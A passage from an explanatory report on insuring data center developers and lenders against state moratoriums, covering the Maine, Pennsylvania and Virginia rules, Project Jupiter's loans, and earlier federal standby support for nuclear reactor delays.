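| Money needed to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200 | $160 million | $480 million |

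The last row matters most to whoever backs the policies. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200. By that standard, the second insurer needs three times as much capital as the first for the same average loss.

The second insurer is also more likely to have a good first year, because it has no claims in 74% of years, compared with 36% for the first. An executive who saw three years in a row without claims might conclude that the business was safer than expected and sell more policies.

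The 41% and one-year-in-ten figures are guesses, and nobody has enough history to estimate either. The November results show that many states can move in the same direction on one night, but the number of claims depends on how many governors follow through, which the results don't show.

### Limiting the damage

An insurer's simplest protection is a cap on how much it sells in each state. With a limit of three example policies per state, an order from one governor could cost it at most $120 million. A cap works less well if many states impose moratoriums at once, because the seven states on Stock and Thornton's list could hold all 20 example policies even with that limit. A cap would also force the insurer to turn away customers in Texas, where demand is probably greatest.

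Short terms let the insurer raise its price or leave a state after an election. A policy that expired on December 31, 2026 would not have covered a moratorium imposed under a governor who takes office in January. A developer with a two-year construction schedule might therefore not want such a policy, and a lender might not accept it as security.

The insurer can also buy reinsurance. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the insurer's losses between $120 million and $320 million in a year. If moratoriums occur independently of one another, the reinsurer would pay about $750,000 a year on average. With one wave year in ten, it would pay about $17 million a year on average. If it charged the same multiple of 1.8 times its expected payout, the cover would then cost the insurer about $30 million of its $72 million in premiums. A reinsurer that has followed the elections will probably not assume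 independence when it sets its price.

Natural catastrophe reinsurance also attracts investors because hurricane losses are largely unrelated to the stock market. Moratorium losses, however, can coincide with a market fall. On the Thursday after the election, the S&P 500 fell more than 4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% as investors expected tighter regulation. An insurer holding technology shares could lose money on its investments in the same week that governors began the halts that led to its claims.

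Another remedy is to stop selling policies in a state once a moratorium looks likely. Arbol's published rule covers only active moratoriums, but nothing prevents it from declining business earlier. This keeps new customers from buying cover against a moratorium they already expect, but the insurer remains responsible for the policies it has already sold.

### Jha's answer

At the launch, Jha was not very worried about more bans, partly because he expected political attitudes to keep changing, as Abbott's have. In November 2025 Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." By the end of June 2026 he wanted to keep data centers out of rural neighborhoods, in September he stopped their permits, and in November he let the permits resume. His pause ended well before a 90-day policy would have paid. But a political change helps the insurer only if it ends a moratorium within the waiting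 period, and the next change in Texas may bring the moratorium back.

Jha's other point, that many data centers do get built, is true but less reassuring to an insurer, because the policy still pays if a moratorium makes a data center open a year late. Neither of Jha's points addresses the accumulation of claims in a single year. An insurer can be right about most years and still run out of money in one bad year.

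Jha made these remarks two weeks before the vote. It is not clear whether Arbol has since changed its prices, its waiting periods or the states where it sells.

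## Restrictions short of a halt in Maine, Pennsylvania and Virginia

Three months before New York's order, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the country's first statewide moratorium, but the governor did not sign it. Later in the year, Pennsylvania and Virginia tightened their rules without stopping construction. Developers in all three states could lose time or money because of politics, but probably none could have collected on a policy with the terms Arbol has described.

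### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine's legislature passed LD 307 in April 2026, which would have barred state and local permits for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. A 13-member council would have studied the effects of data centers and reported by February 1, 2027. Democratic legislators supported the bill almost unanimously, but its backers were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

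Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24 because of a single project. In her veto message, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data center in the town of Jay. Jay's paper mill had closed in 2023, and the developer planned to reuse its buildings, water supply and electrical infrastructure. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developer estimated as many as 1,000 and 150, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Mills had asked lawmakers to exempt the project, and she wrote that she would have signed the bill if they had.

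The legislature sustained the veto the following week. Mills set up an advisory council the same day (Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). The bill's supporters turned to local governments. Seth Berry, director of the advocacy group Our Power, predicted that Mainers would act "community by community" (Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026)).

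Accounts differ on how much the bill would have stopped. w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* reported that it would have halted even permitted projects already under way. Mills's message describes only a moratorium on permitting, so a developer with all its permits could probably have kept building. The Jay project had several permits but apparently needed more, so it was at risk under either account.

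The Jay project also had the most to lose while the bill was pending. A bank considering a loan in early April had to allow for a halt of a year or more, and some contracts let a party withdraw because of a pending law. There appears to be no public estimate of what the uncertainty cost. If, hypothetically, a lender held back for two months and construction prices rose 2% in that time, a $550 million project would cost $11 million more, even with the bill vetoed.

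A moratorium policy would have paid nothing, because the reported trigger requires a government action to take effect and the bill did not become law. It would have become law if lawmakers had agreed to exempt the Jay project. Other large projects in Maine that still needed permits could then have had claims, though the Jay developer would not. To price coverage for a site elsewhere in the state, an insurer would therefore have needed to know how important the closed mill in the governor's home county was to her.

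### Pennsylvania's two permit tracks

On August 18, Governor Josh Shapiro changed how Pennsylvania handles environmental permits for data centers with peak demand above 25 megawatts. Under *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), how quickly a project moves through permitting depends on whether its developer signs a binding agreement with the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP).

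A developer that wants the faster track must notify DEP, meet with its staff and sign the agreement before submitting any new application. DEP then reviews each application as it arrives, but issues permits only after the project has all its local approvals. If the developer doesn't sign, DEP can't start reviewing until the project has its local approvals and any water authorizations it needs. It also can't issue any permit until it has received and reviewed all the applications.

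The governor's announcement made the order sound stricter than it is. According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026), DEP is to evaluate applications only from developers that have made the commitment. But the order provides for developers that haven't, so refusing to sign slows a project without ending it.

Suppose local approvals take ten months and DEP's reviews take eight. A developer that signs can go through both at the same time and have its permits soon after month ten, while one that refuses must wait until month ten for DEP to begin and gets its permits in month 18. At the $250,000 a day assumed for the example policy, the extra eight months would cost about $60 million.

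The true cost would often be lower, because a developer still waiting for permits may not have hired its contractors. But it can't easily build in the meantime. *Data Center Legal Risks* (Chen, Viswanathan and Feltman-Frank, 2026) notes that large data centers generally need air permits before construction starts, and that permitting timelines can materially affect the schedule. For projects that have hired contractors, *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) lists idle labor, equipment storage and extended insurance or bonding among the costs of delay.

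Signing is expensive too. DEP's template agreement runs to 33 pages, which Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) summarizes. Among other things, the developer must:

- secure enough additional generating capacity to cover the project's full peak demand
- pay for the grid upgrades the project causes
- offer the host municipality and county a community benefit agreement
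- create at least 200 jobs at prevailing wages, and later 50 permanent jobs paying at least 125% of the statewide average
- use batteries or low-emission generators for backup power

The template proposes penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy commitments, though each developer can negotiate the amounts. For a 100-megawatt data center, that is $2.5 million to $10 million a day. At the top rate, four days of violations would cost as much as the example policy pays for a moratorium.

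A developer that refuses to sign also gives up Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption for data center equipment, because the revenue department now requires a signed agreement with each new application. At the state's 6% rate, the tax on $1 billion of servers would be $60 million. The tenant might pay that tax instead of the developer, but would then have a good reason to consider another state.

Aton and Marshall (2026) wrote in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that the order would "effectively halt" new projects that local officials oppose. That probably overstates its effect, since a developer that couldn't get zoning approval already couldn't build before August. The order matters more where local officials are slow or undecided. Pennsylvania's townships have no power to adopt moratoriums, but a township that takes a year to decide on a zoning application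 now delays the state permits as well.

### Virginia's tighter rules

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Tightens Data Center Restrictions Amid Political Backlash* (2026). On September 18, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed an order that made the state less favorable to new ones. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (2026) sets out five "essential pillars" for the industry: openness, the environment, power costs, clean energy and jobs. The order mainly instructs state agencies. For instance, the state's chief energy officer has 120 days to publish model questions that local governments can put to developers. Developers therefore have few new duties so far, though they have lost some help.

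Under Virginia's Executive Order 22, data center projects expected to use at least 25 megawatts no longer qualify for expedited state permitting or for state programs that prepare sites for construction, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). State agencies can't sign new nondisclosure agreements about data centers. The order doesn't expressly cancel existing approvals.

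How much time a developer loses depends on how much faster the expedited process was. If it would have saved 90 days, losing it would cost the developer $22.5 million at the same rate of $250,000 a day. An attorney quoted in *Virginia's new data center rules raise questions for construction* (Obando, 2026) said the biggest consequences aren't yet known.

More changes could come in 2027. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom* that Spanberger wants the legislature to end automatic local approval for data centers above 25 megawatts and to require larger financial commitments from developers up front. Some developers that need only routine approval today would then need a favorable vote. Virginia's local governments can't adopt moratoriums, but they could then turn down large projects one at a time. A moratorium policy probably wouldn't cover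 those refusals, because each would stop a single project rather than a class of projects.

Other measures in Virginia raise costs without affecting the schedule much. Since July 1, data centers have owed a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, capped at $600 million a year industry-wide (Virginia Business). A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe about $9.6 million, minus its share of any refund of tax collected above the cap. State regulators have also made data centers and other large customers pay for certain new transmission lines, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*. A developer that knows about such charges early enough can include them in the rent, which is harder to do with a delay of unknown length.

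New rules can also make developers hurry. Virginia's environmental regulator, DEQ, now generally expects data centers' backup generators to have catalysts and particulate filters. A law with a July 1 deadline led developers to rush for permits under the old standard. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law* reports that one company asked to install 280 generators the day after the governor signed the law. Another filed for part of its campus a day before the deadline, which left three more buildings subject to the stricter standard. Spanberger has since told NBC that her order will also crack down on older diesel generators (Newsroom America's *Spanberger Touts Crackdown on Data Center Backup Generators on NBC Nightly News* (2026)).

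The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, which opposes data centers, welcomed the order but said it wouldn't stop projects already in motion, such as a proposed Google campus in Botetourt County. The group is still asking for a moratorium.

### Why an insurer would cover only a halt

The next table applies the four questions to each state as if the example policy had been in force at the time.

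| | Maine's bill | Pennsylvania's order | Virginia's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a covered action? | No, it never took effect | Probably not, since DEP still issues permits | Probably not, since ordinary permitting continues |
| Does it bind the insured project? | No | Yes, if the project is above 25 megawatts and applies for a permit after August 18 | Partly, if a project of at least 25 megawatts wanted faster review or state help |
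| Does it outlast 90 days? | The waiting period never began | Yes, as of November 17 | It will on December 18 if still in force |
| Does the payment match the loss? | $0, against the cost of the uncertainty | $0, against a slower review or an expensive agreement | $0, against slower permits and higher costs |

Pennsylvania's order has no end date, so it would outlast almost any waiting period. If a policy covered every government act that slowed a project, each insured developer subject to the order could have claimed $40 million on November 17, even one that had signed the agreement and lost no time.

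An insurer could try to avoid this by paying only for the delay an order actually caused, but it would need to know how long the review would have taken without the order. Suppose similar permits used to take between 150 and 400 days, and a developer gets its permit after 330. The developer compares this with the fastest case and claims 180 days of delay. The insurer replies that 330 days is within the normal range. Settling the dispute would take experts and months of reading DEP's files, which is the kind of work parametric insurance is supposed to avoid. A moratorium has a text and an effective date, so the two sides have much less to argue about.

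The developer also controls part of the timetable. It can submit an incomplete drawing or take six weeks to answer a question from DEP. The insurer would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate, as it would with a provoked moratorium. A developer has far less control over how long a moratorium lasts.

A fixed deadline would be easier to insure. The policy could pay if an agency had not decided within 365 days of receiving a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for the developer. Pennsylvania's PAyback program offers a small version of this by refunding an applicant's fee when an agency misses its deadline. But under Shapiro's order, the clock for a large data center starts only after the project has its local approvals, and developers that don't sign the agreement get no guarantee. A private insurer would have good reason to set conditions at least as strict.

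Late permits are also probably much more common than moratoriums. If one application in five missed the deadline, the expected payout on a $40 million policy would be $8 million. At the earlier multiple of 1.8, the premium would be $14.4 million. A developer paying roughly $1.8 million, about the same as for the example policy, could insure only $5 million.

The narrow trigger keeps the premium affordable, but it leaves the buyer uninsured against a loss that may be just as large. In the Pennsylvania illustration, a developer that refused to sign would pay a $1.73 million premium, lose $60 million to slower permits and receive no payout. A lender might also assume from the word "regulatory" in the product's name that the policy covers any delay caused by regulators.

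Shapiro and Spanberger both faced strong opposition to data centers and chose stricter rules over a moratorium. If more governors do the same, the gap could grow, with Arbol paying fewer claims even as developers lose more time and money to politics.

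## Oracle's New Mexico data center and its lenders

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre data center campus under construction in Santa Teresa, in southern New Mexico. In 2026 the state rejected a pipeline for the project, the tenant warned that it might be late in paying full rent, and the price of the project's loans fell. None of this involved a moratorium, so a bank that had required the example policy would have received no payout.

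### Who owns, rents and finances the campus

The campus is part of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centers across the United States. Oracle will rent the campus to supply OpenAI with computing power. *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese-language news brief from 钛媒体, puts Oracle's contract with OpenAI at $300 billion and describes the campus as central to it. The campus is expected to cost nearly $165 billion, according to Zepeda (2026), in *Oracle releases new energy-specific proposals for "Project Jupiter" in Santa Teresa*.

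The developer is a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, which has put in about $3 billion of its own money as equity. Equity absorbs losses before the loans do. Kruppa explains in *OpenAI’s Stargate Project Gets $3 Billion Blue Owl Investment* that Blue Owl takes the riskiest part of such projects, which makes them more attractive to cautious lenders like banks.

Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks had agreed to lend roughly $18 billion. Four of them, including Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas, led the deal and planned to sell some of the debt to other investors. Oracle's commitment to rent the campus helped the developer get the loans, so the banks relied on Oracle's finances as well as the project's.

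### Local opposition and the missing power supply

Residents have fought the project since at least 2025, mainly over water and air quality. The developers say there is plenty of water, but some residents doubt it (Burnett (2026), *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*). In July, a county commission meeting drew more opponents and supporters than it could seat (Griego (2026), *Project Jupiter meeting draws strong reactions from Doña Ana County residents*).

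New Mexico is spending more than $3 million from a job training program to support 95 hires at the data center (D'Ammassa, 2026, *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*). But the state's land office refused an application for a natural gas pipeline to the campus, which was originally going to run on 2.2 gigawatts of gas turbines. Oracle released revised power plans at the start of July.

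By October 19, crews were at work on the site but had not started on the microgrid, the campus's own power system. The developers were still waiting for state regulators to decide on an air quality permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). The buildings can't earn their full rent without electricity, so a late permit could delay the whole campus even if construction stays on schedule.

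### Oracle's force majeure notice

A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract, or gives it more time, when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent Blue Owl's unit a notice under such a clause. Oracle wanted to postpone payments if the campus failed to open in 2028 as planned, not to withdraw, according to Natarajan, Ford and Seligson (2026), in *Oracle Cites ‘Force Majeure’ on Controversial New Mexico Data Center*.

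If both sides agree that a force majeure event has disrupted the power supply, Oracle could start paying rent three years later. It would still owe other costs in the meantime, and rent for the full lease term after that. Oracle called such notices commonplace and denied that they establish a delay. Two weeks earlier, it had told investors that the New Mexico project was "definitely on track." Blue Owl said the notice didn't change anyone's financial commitments.

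The Reuters story *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) cites an unnamed source on who would pay for a delay. The source says that Oracle is responsible for securing power, must pay the debt costs and can't end the lease under any circumstances. Oracle would therefore have to show that something beyond its control had kept it from securing power. A regulator's refusal might qualify, but that could be harder to argue if Oracle had chosen a power plan that was likely to meet resistance.

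According to the same source, Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% once the project is complete. A delay would prolong the lower rate. On $3 billion, the difference is about $60 million a year, or $180 million over three years. Blue Owl would still receive the higher rent for the full term afterward, so the delay would only postpone most of that income.

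If this account is right, Oracle bears the largest cost of a delay, because it has to pay for the debt on a campus it can't fully use. As the tenant, Oracle would then have more reason to want insurance than the developer and financiers Arbol would sell to.

### The fall in the loans' price

The loans had lost value before the notice became public. On September 18, the Financial Times reported that banks in the lending group were quoting prices of 89 to 91 cents per dollar of debt, according to a Chinese-language account of the report, 金融界's *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026). Healthy loans of this kind usually trade close to 100 cents. At 89 to 91 cents, $18 billion of loans would be worth $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion.

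The banks' effort to sell the debt more widely had also stalled, leaving them with more of it than they had planned to hold. In Chinese coverage of the report, 钛媒体's headline attributes the pressure to local opposition, while 金融界 links the stalled sale to Oracle's heavy borrowing and weakening credit. In July, S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Both causes probably contributed, but moratorium insurance would not cover Oracle's credit risk.

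After news of the notice, the cost of insuring against an Oracle default rose, and investors briefly demanded a higher return on other data center debt that depends on Oracle as a tenant (Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). Peck also quotes a portfolio manager who saw a benefit for Oracle's bondholders, since nobody would want Oracle paying rent on a data center that doesn't exist yet. But the project doesn't receive the rent Oracle saves by waiting, so the delay can help Oracle's bondholders and hurt the project's lenders.

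When investors can buy an existing loan at a discount, developers may have to pay more interest on new ones. Suppose, for example, that a loan pays 7% interest and has four years left. An investor who buys it at 90 cents on the dollar and is repaid in full earns about 10% a year, so that investor has little reason to make a similar new loan at 7%. If a developer borrowing $2 billion had to pay three percentage points more, its interest bill would rise by $60 million a year, even if its own county welcomed the project.

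### Why lenders worry about delay

A construction lender normally gets its money back from the rent on the finished building, or from a new loan based on that rent. During a delay, interest keeps accruing but the rent doesn't start. If the borrower runs out of cash, the lender has to lend more, accept late payment or take over an unfinished building that few buyers would want.

At an assumed interest rate of 7%, an $18 billion loan accrues about $105 million in interest a month once the borrower has drawn all of it. The example policy's $40 million would cover less than two weeks of that interest. Developers usually draw construction loans in stages, so the interest is lower early on. The table shows how long the same payment would cover interest on smaller balances.

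| Amount borrowed so far | Interest per month at 7% | How long $40 million would last |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $2.3 million | 17 months |
| $2 billion | $11.7 million | 3.4 months |
| $9 billion | $52.5 million | 23 days |
| $18 billion | $105 million | 12 days |

The policy would pay nothing during its 90-day waiting period, when about $311 million in interest would build up on a fully drawn $18 billion loan.

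Losing the tenant would be worse than months of extra interest. Some data center leases let the tenant leave if the building is finished too late. Suppose a lease allows this after a 180-day delay and a one-year moratorium stops the work. The insurance pays on day 91, but on day 181 the tenant can still move to another state. The bank then has a half-finished building, no tenant and $40 million, some of it already spent on interest. Oracle reportedly has no such right at Project Jupiter, which makes these loans safer than many others as long as Oracle can pay.

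### Concern beyond New Mexico

S&P warned on October 23 that moratoriums and cancellations could lower the credit ratings of data center projects. It tracked 146 delayed or canceled projects in the United States and linked about three-quarters of them to local opposition, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says* (2026). It also warned of rent credits, which reduce a tenant's rent to compensate for late delivery, and of tenants' rights to end their leases. The effect on ratings had been minimal so far.

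S&P's warning is broader than Arbol's policy because it covers "permitting slowdowns" as well as moratoriums. One of the five states S&P examined is Pennsylvania, where Governor Shapiro's order slows permits without halting them. A lender loses the same interest whether a county bans construction or an agency takes an extra year to issue a permit.

Some banks have started to reduce their exposure. Two days after the November elections, the Dutch bank ING reportedly offered about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million in one auction, including a $25 million share of the Project Jupiter debt. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, called this the first open test of the price of Stargate-related debt. Bids were due on November 19, but the result does not appear to be public. By then, Société Générale was also looking to sell, bringing the two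 banks' planned sales to as much as $800 million. 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) attributed the sales partly to fears of tighter regulation after the elections. A bank can also sell loans because it has too many of one kind, and nobody has said that these borrowers are in trouble.

Political opposition is only one of the lenders' concerns. American banks pulled back from another Oracle campus, in Michigan, because they doubted that demand for AI infrastructure would last, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*. In May, before New York and Texas imposed their pauses, the rating agency Moody's considered chip shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, Fortune (2026) reported.

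AI companies that depend on data centers have also acknowledged the risk. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly filed to sell shares on October 26, it told investors that data center development had caused public controversy and regulatory scrutiny. It warned that trouble securing enough electricity could limit its ability to expand computing capacity and serve customers (Raimonde (2026), in *Anthropic Filing Reveals Concerns Over Data Center Pushback*). Companies list many possible problems in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disruption is. But lenders have reason to care if a data center's future user expects political trouble.

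### How construction contracts divide the cost

When a government stops work on a site, the construction contract determines how the developer and the contractor share the cost. *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction* (Ambler, 2026) explains the main clauses from the contractor's side. Contractors on data center projects often owe a fixed penalty for missing a deadline, so they need extra time as well as payment for idle workers and equipment.

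| Clause | When it helps the contractor | Extra time | Extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | New rules require a different design or different work | Usually | Usually |
| Delay | Depends on whether it includes delays caused by outsiders | If included | If included |
| Force majeure | An event beyond either party's control stops the work | Usually | Usually not |
| Change in law | A new law or other government action affects the work | If agreed | If agreed |

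These clauses can conflict if a moratorium counts as both force majeure and a change in law. One may entitle the contractor to only extra time, while the other entitles it to extra time and money. Some force majeure clauses also exclude late government approvals, so a contractor could owe penalties for a delay it couldn't prevent.

How the developer and contractor split the costs of a delay affects how closely an insurance payment matches the developer's loss. Suppose $70,000 of the $250,000 daily loss in the earlier example is the cost of an idle contractor, and a moratorium lasts 120 days. If the developer must compensate the contractor, it loses $30 million. If the contractor gets only extra time, the developer loses $21.6 million and the contractor loses the other $8.4 million. The example policy pays the developer $40 million either way, and the contractor gets none of it unless its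 contract with the developer provides for that.

Some force majeure clauses apply only to events that the parties could not have foreseen. Ambler asks whether government action against data centers still qualifies, given how much hostility to them has grown. A developer that has paid $1.73 million for Arbol's policy could find it harder to argue to its tenant or contractor that a moratorium was unforeseeable.

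Pending laws cause a different problem, because the contract may have no clause that covers them. While Maine's legislature was considering its moratorium, a developer might have wanted to stop pouring concrete until the governor decided. But the law had not changed, and nothing prevented the contractor from working. Unless the contract said otherwise, the developer would probably have had to pay for the idle time. A policy like Arbol's wouldn't have reimbursed that cost. Ambler recommends that contracts address pending and anticipated legislation by name. They could, for example, let the developer pause for up to 60 days at an agreed daily rate.

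### Project Jupiter under the example policy

Arbol's insurance probably does not cover the refused pipeline or the undecided air permit. The land office rejected one application and environmental regulators are still reviewing the other, but neither agency has halted a class of projects. If the insurance covered ordinary refusals, the insurer would be taking on the risk that a developer's application was poor.

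Both still affect the insured project more directly than many county moratoriums affect the sites within their borders. However, they affect its power supply, while work continues elsewhere on the campus. A policy that pays only when construction stops might not pay out even if the electricity never arrived.

The waiting period would also be hard to apply. The land office's refusal came in the summer and is probably more than 90 days old, but a refusal doesn't remain "in force" the way a moratorium does. Oracle can propose another route or source of power. For the air permit, the insurer and the buyer would have to agree on the day a normal review became a delay.

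The policy would therefore have paid nothing on a project whose loans had lost $1.6 billion to $2 billion in market value. Even a full payment would have equaled about 2% of that loss.

New Mexico's newly elected governor has promised a halt, so a real moratorium could still come. It could delay the microgrid if it froze state permits before the air permit was issued. If it exempted projects under construction, lawyers would have to decide whether the exemption covered a power system that nobody had started building. A broadly worded policy might pay in that case, and the payout would cover about 12 days of interest on the full loan.

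### Whether the policy could change a lender's decision

The example policy is too small to matter for a loan as large as Project Jupiter's. Covering a year's interest on $18 billion would take about $1.26 billion of insurance, roughly 32 times the example policy. At the earlier price, the premium would be about $54 million a year. A project of this size might afford that, but finding an insurer would be harder. The coverage would be nine times the most that Descartes offers data centers for natural hazards, and the insurer could owe all of it on one site.

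On a $400 million loan, the same $40 million would cover 17 months of interest, longer than a typical one-year moratorium. A bank could reasonably wait for the moratorium to end instead of forcing a sale. If the bank lowered its interest rate by 0.43 percentage points because of the policy, the developer would save about $1.73 million a year, enough to pay the premium. Hartwig's view that the insurance could calm nervous investors is more plausible for a loan of this size.

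Even then, the policy's single trigger limits its benefit. Suppose a bank sees a 20% chance of a serious delay, with three percentage points coming from moratoriums. The policy doesn't cover the other 17, which come from risks such as late equipment, refused permits and a tenant in financial trouble. It could change the bank's decision on a project that has its power, its tenant and most of its permits but is in a county that may soon vote on a moratorium. It would help little with a project that has Project Jupiter's problems.

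A bank would also want to know who pays the claim. Loan agreements commonly require insurers to have a minimum financial strength rating, and Arbol has not publicly named the insurer behind this policy. That insurer would be under the most strain if many states imposed moratoriums in the same year, when the bank would also have the most borrowers in difficulty. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) raises the concern that AI projects combine loans, insurance and payments tied to construction milestones so tightly that one failure can expose both lenders and insurers to losses.

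The policy's wording would matter to a lender as much as the rating. The lender would want the insurer to pay it directly, even if the developer had concealed something when applying for the insurance. It would also want the cover to last as long as the loan, which a one-year policy usually wouldn't. No bank appears to have said publicly that it would offer better terms to a developer with this insurance.

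## Earlier cover for government-caused delay: nuclear plants and pandemics

Insurance against a government stopping someone's business existed before Arbol's policy, but two earlier examples found few buyers. In 2005 Congress offered to compensate the builders of new nuclear reactors if regulators or lawsuits delayed the projects. In 2018 three companies launched a policy covering business losses in epidemics, less than two years before governments closed much of the world economy.

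### Federal cover for reactor delays

US reactor owners historically needed one license to build a plant and another to run it, so an owner could spend billions of dollars and then wait for permission to operate. A 1992 law provided for a combined license, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still had to confirm that the finished plant had passed a list of inspections and tests. By 2005 no company had been through that step, and the industry often blamed licensing delays for past cost overruns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy*.

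Section 638 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered owners "standby support" for up to six reactors. It covered delays in reaching full power caused by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) missing its schedule for reviewing the tests, by NRC hearings before the plant opened, or by litigation. The terms, set out in the U.S. Code's *Standby support for certain nuclear plant delays*, were much better for the reactors built first.

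| | First two reactors | Next four reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible costs paid | 100% | 50% |
| Waiting period | None | 180 days |
| Maximum per contract | $500 million | $250 million |

Eligible costs were payments on the plant's debt and the extra cost of buying electricity elsewhere to meet supply contracts. The law excluded delays caused by the owner's failure to follow the law, by events within its control, or by "normal business risks."

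The Department of Energy's *Standby Support for Certain Nuclear Plant Delays* (2006), the program's final rule, lists state and local government decisions as an example of normal business risks, although a lawsuit over such a decision might still be covered. The department based this clause on standard insurance contracts for large construction projects. The program therefore generally did not cover the event that Arbol insures.

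The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was completed in the 1980s but never opened commercially, largely because Suffolk County and New York State refused to take part in evacuation planning.

The department could sign a contract only after Congress had appropriated enough money to cover the contract's expected cost or the owner had paid that amount as a premium. If the department later raised its estimate of the cost of covering the plant's debt, the Treasury paid the difference.

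### Paying for delay without encouraging it

The Department of Energy refused to pay for idle workers and equipment, partly because it worried that generous cover would make owners slower. It also warned that covering every pause during a lawsuit would create a "perverse incentive" to stop work unnecessarily. The law required owners to use due diligence to shorten any delay.

The next table applies the federal terms to the data center developer from the earlier examples, which loses $250,000 a day. It counts the whole loss as eligible, although the federal program would have excluded the cost of idle contractors.

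| Length of the halt | Terms for the first two reactors | Terms for the next four reactors | Example policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $15 million | $0 | $0 |
| 120 days | $30 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 365 days | $91.25 million | $23.1 million | $40 million |

A developer insured on the terms for the next four reactors would always bear at least half of each day's loss, so it would save money by settling with the county sooner. Under the example policy, a developer on day 80 would do better to wait for the payment than to settle.

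This design makes claims slower and more contentious. A reactor owner had to prove that a covered event had happened and had delayed full power, and then show how much the delay had cost. If the NRC reviewed a test late but construction was behind schedule anyway, the owner would receive nothing. Disputes went to mediation and then to a federal contract appeals board. Arbol's fixed payment avoids most of this work.

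### Why no reactor owner bought it

In late 2014, the Congressional Research Service wrote that "no applicant has pursued the incentive." No one appears to have signed a contract since, so the program has apparently never paid a claim. The rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

The Congressional Research Service did not give a reason, but several are likely. Cheap natural gas and rising construction costs led companies to drop or suspend many plans. Only four reactors started construction under the new licenses. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, while the owner of the other two, in South Carolina, stopped building them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

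Owners also couldn't find out the price in advance, so they couldn't budget a firm figure for it. The industry asked for a standard premium, but the Department of Energy said the law required a separate calculation for each contract, which it would repeat before signing, probably several years later. In its four hypothetical examples, the expected cost of $500 million of cover, with no profit added, was $14 million to $27 million, or 2.8% to 5.4% of the maximum payment. The comparable figure for the example policy is 2.4% for a single year, so the federal price doesn't look excessive.

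The department had at most six potential customers, far fewer than Arbol has, so it had almost no way to spread the risk. The industry suggested basing the premium on what government agencies and private insurers charged for political risk insurance abroad. The department refused because those insurers spread their risk across many countries and projects.

The insured delays may also have seemed unlikely. The Department of Energy found that courts had suspended only three of about 123 operating licenses since 1973. The longest suspension lasted 75 days, which is shorter than the 90-day waiting period in the example policy. The department still assumed a ten-month delay in its estimates, because a plant would need time for other work after a suspension ended. The department knew how many licenses had been at risk, but nobody has a comparable count of data center sites.

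Federal loan guarantees offered Vogtle's owners much more than standby support did. In February 2014, two of the owners signed agreements for $6.5 billion in guarantees, and the government charged them nothing for the expected cost of a default. Southern Company, the plant's lead owner, estimated that its share of the guarantees would cut its financing costs by up to $250 million. A guarantee protects the lender if the borrower defaults for almost any reason, while standby support covered only a few causes of delay.

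Standby support would probably have paid Vogtle's owners little even if they had bought it. The reactors opened about seven years late, mainly because of construction problems, which the program did not cover because it treated them as within the owner's control.

### The government as insurer and regulator

Under section 638, the federal government insured plant owners against delays that it might cause itself. Having to pay for these delays could have given the government a useful incentive to avoid them, but it could also have pressured safety reviewers to approve a plant too quickly. Both effects were probably weak, since the NRC is a separate agency and would not have paid claims from its own budget.

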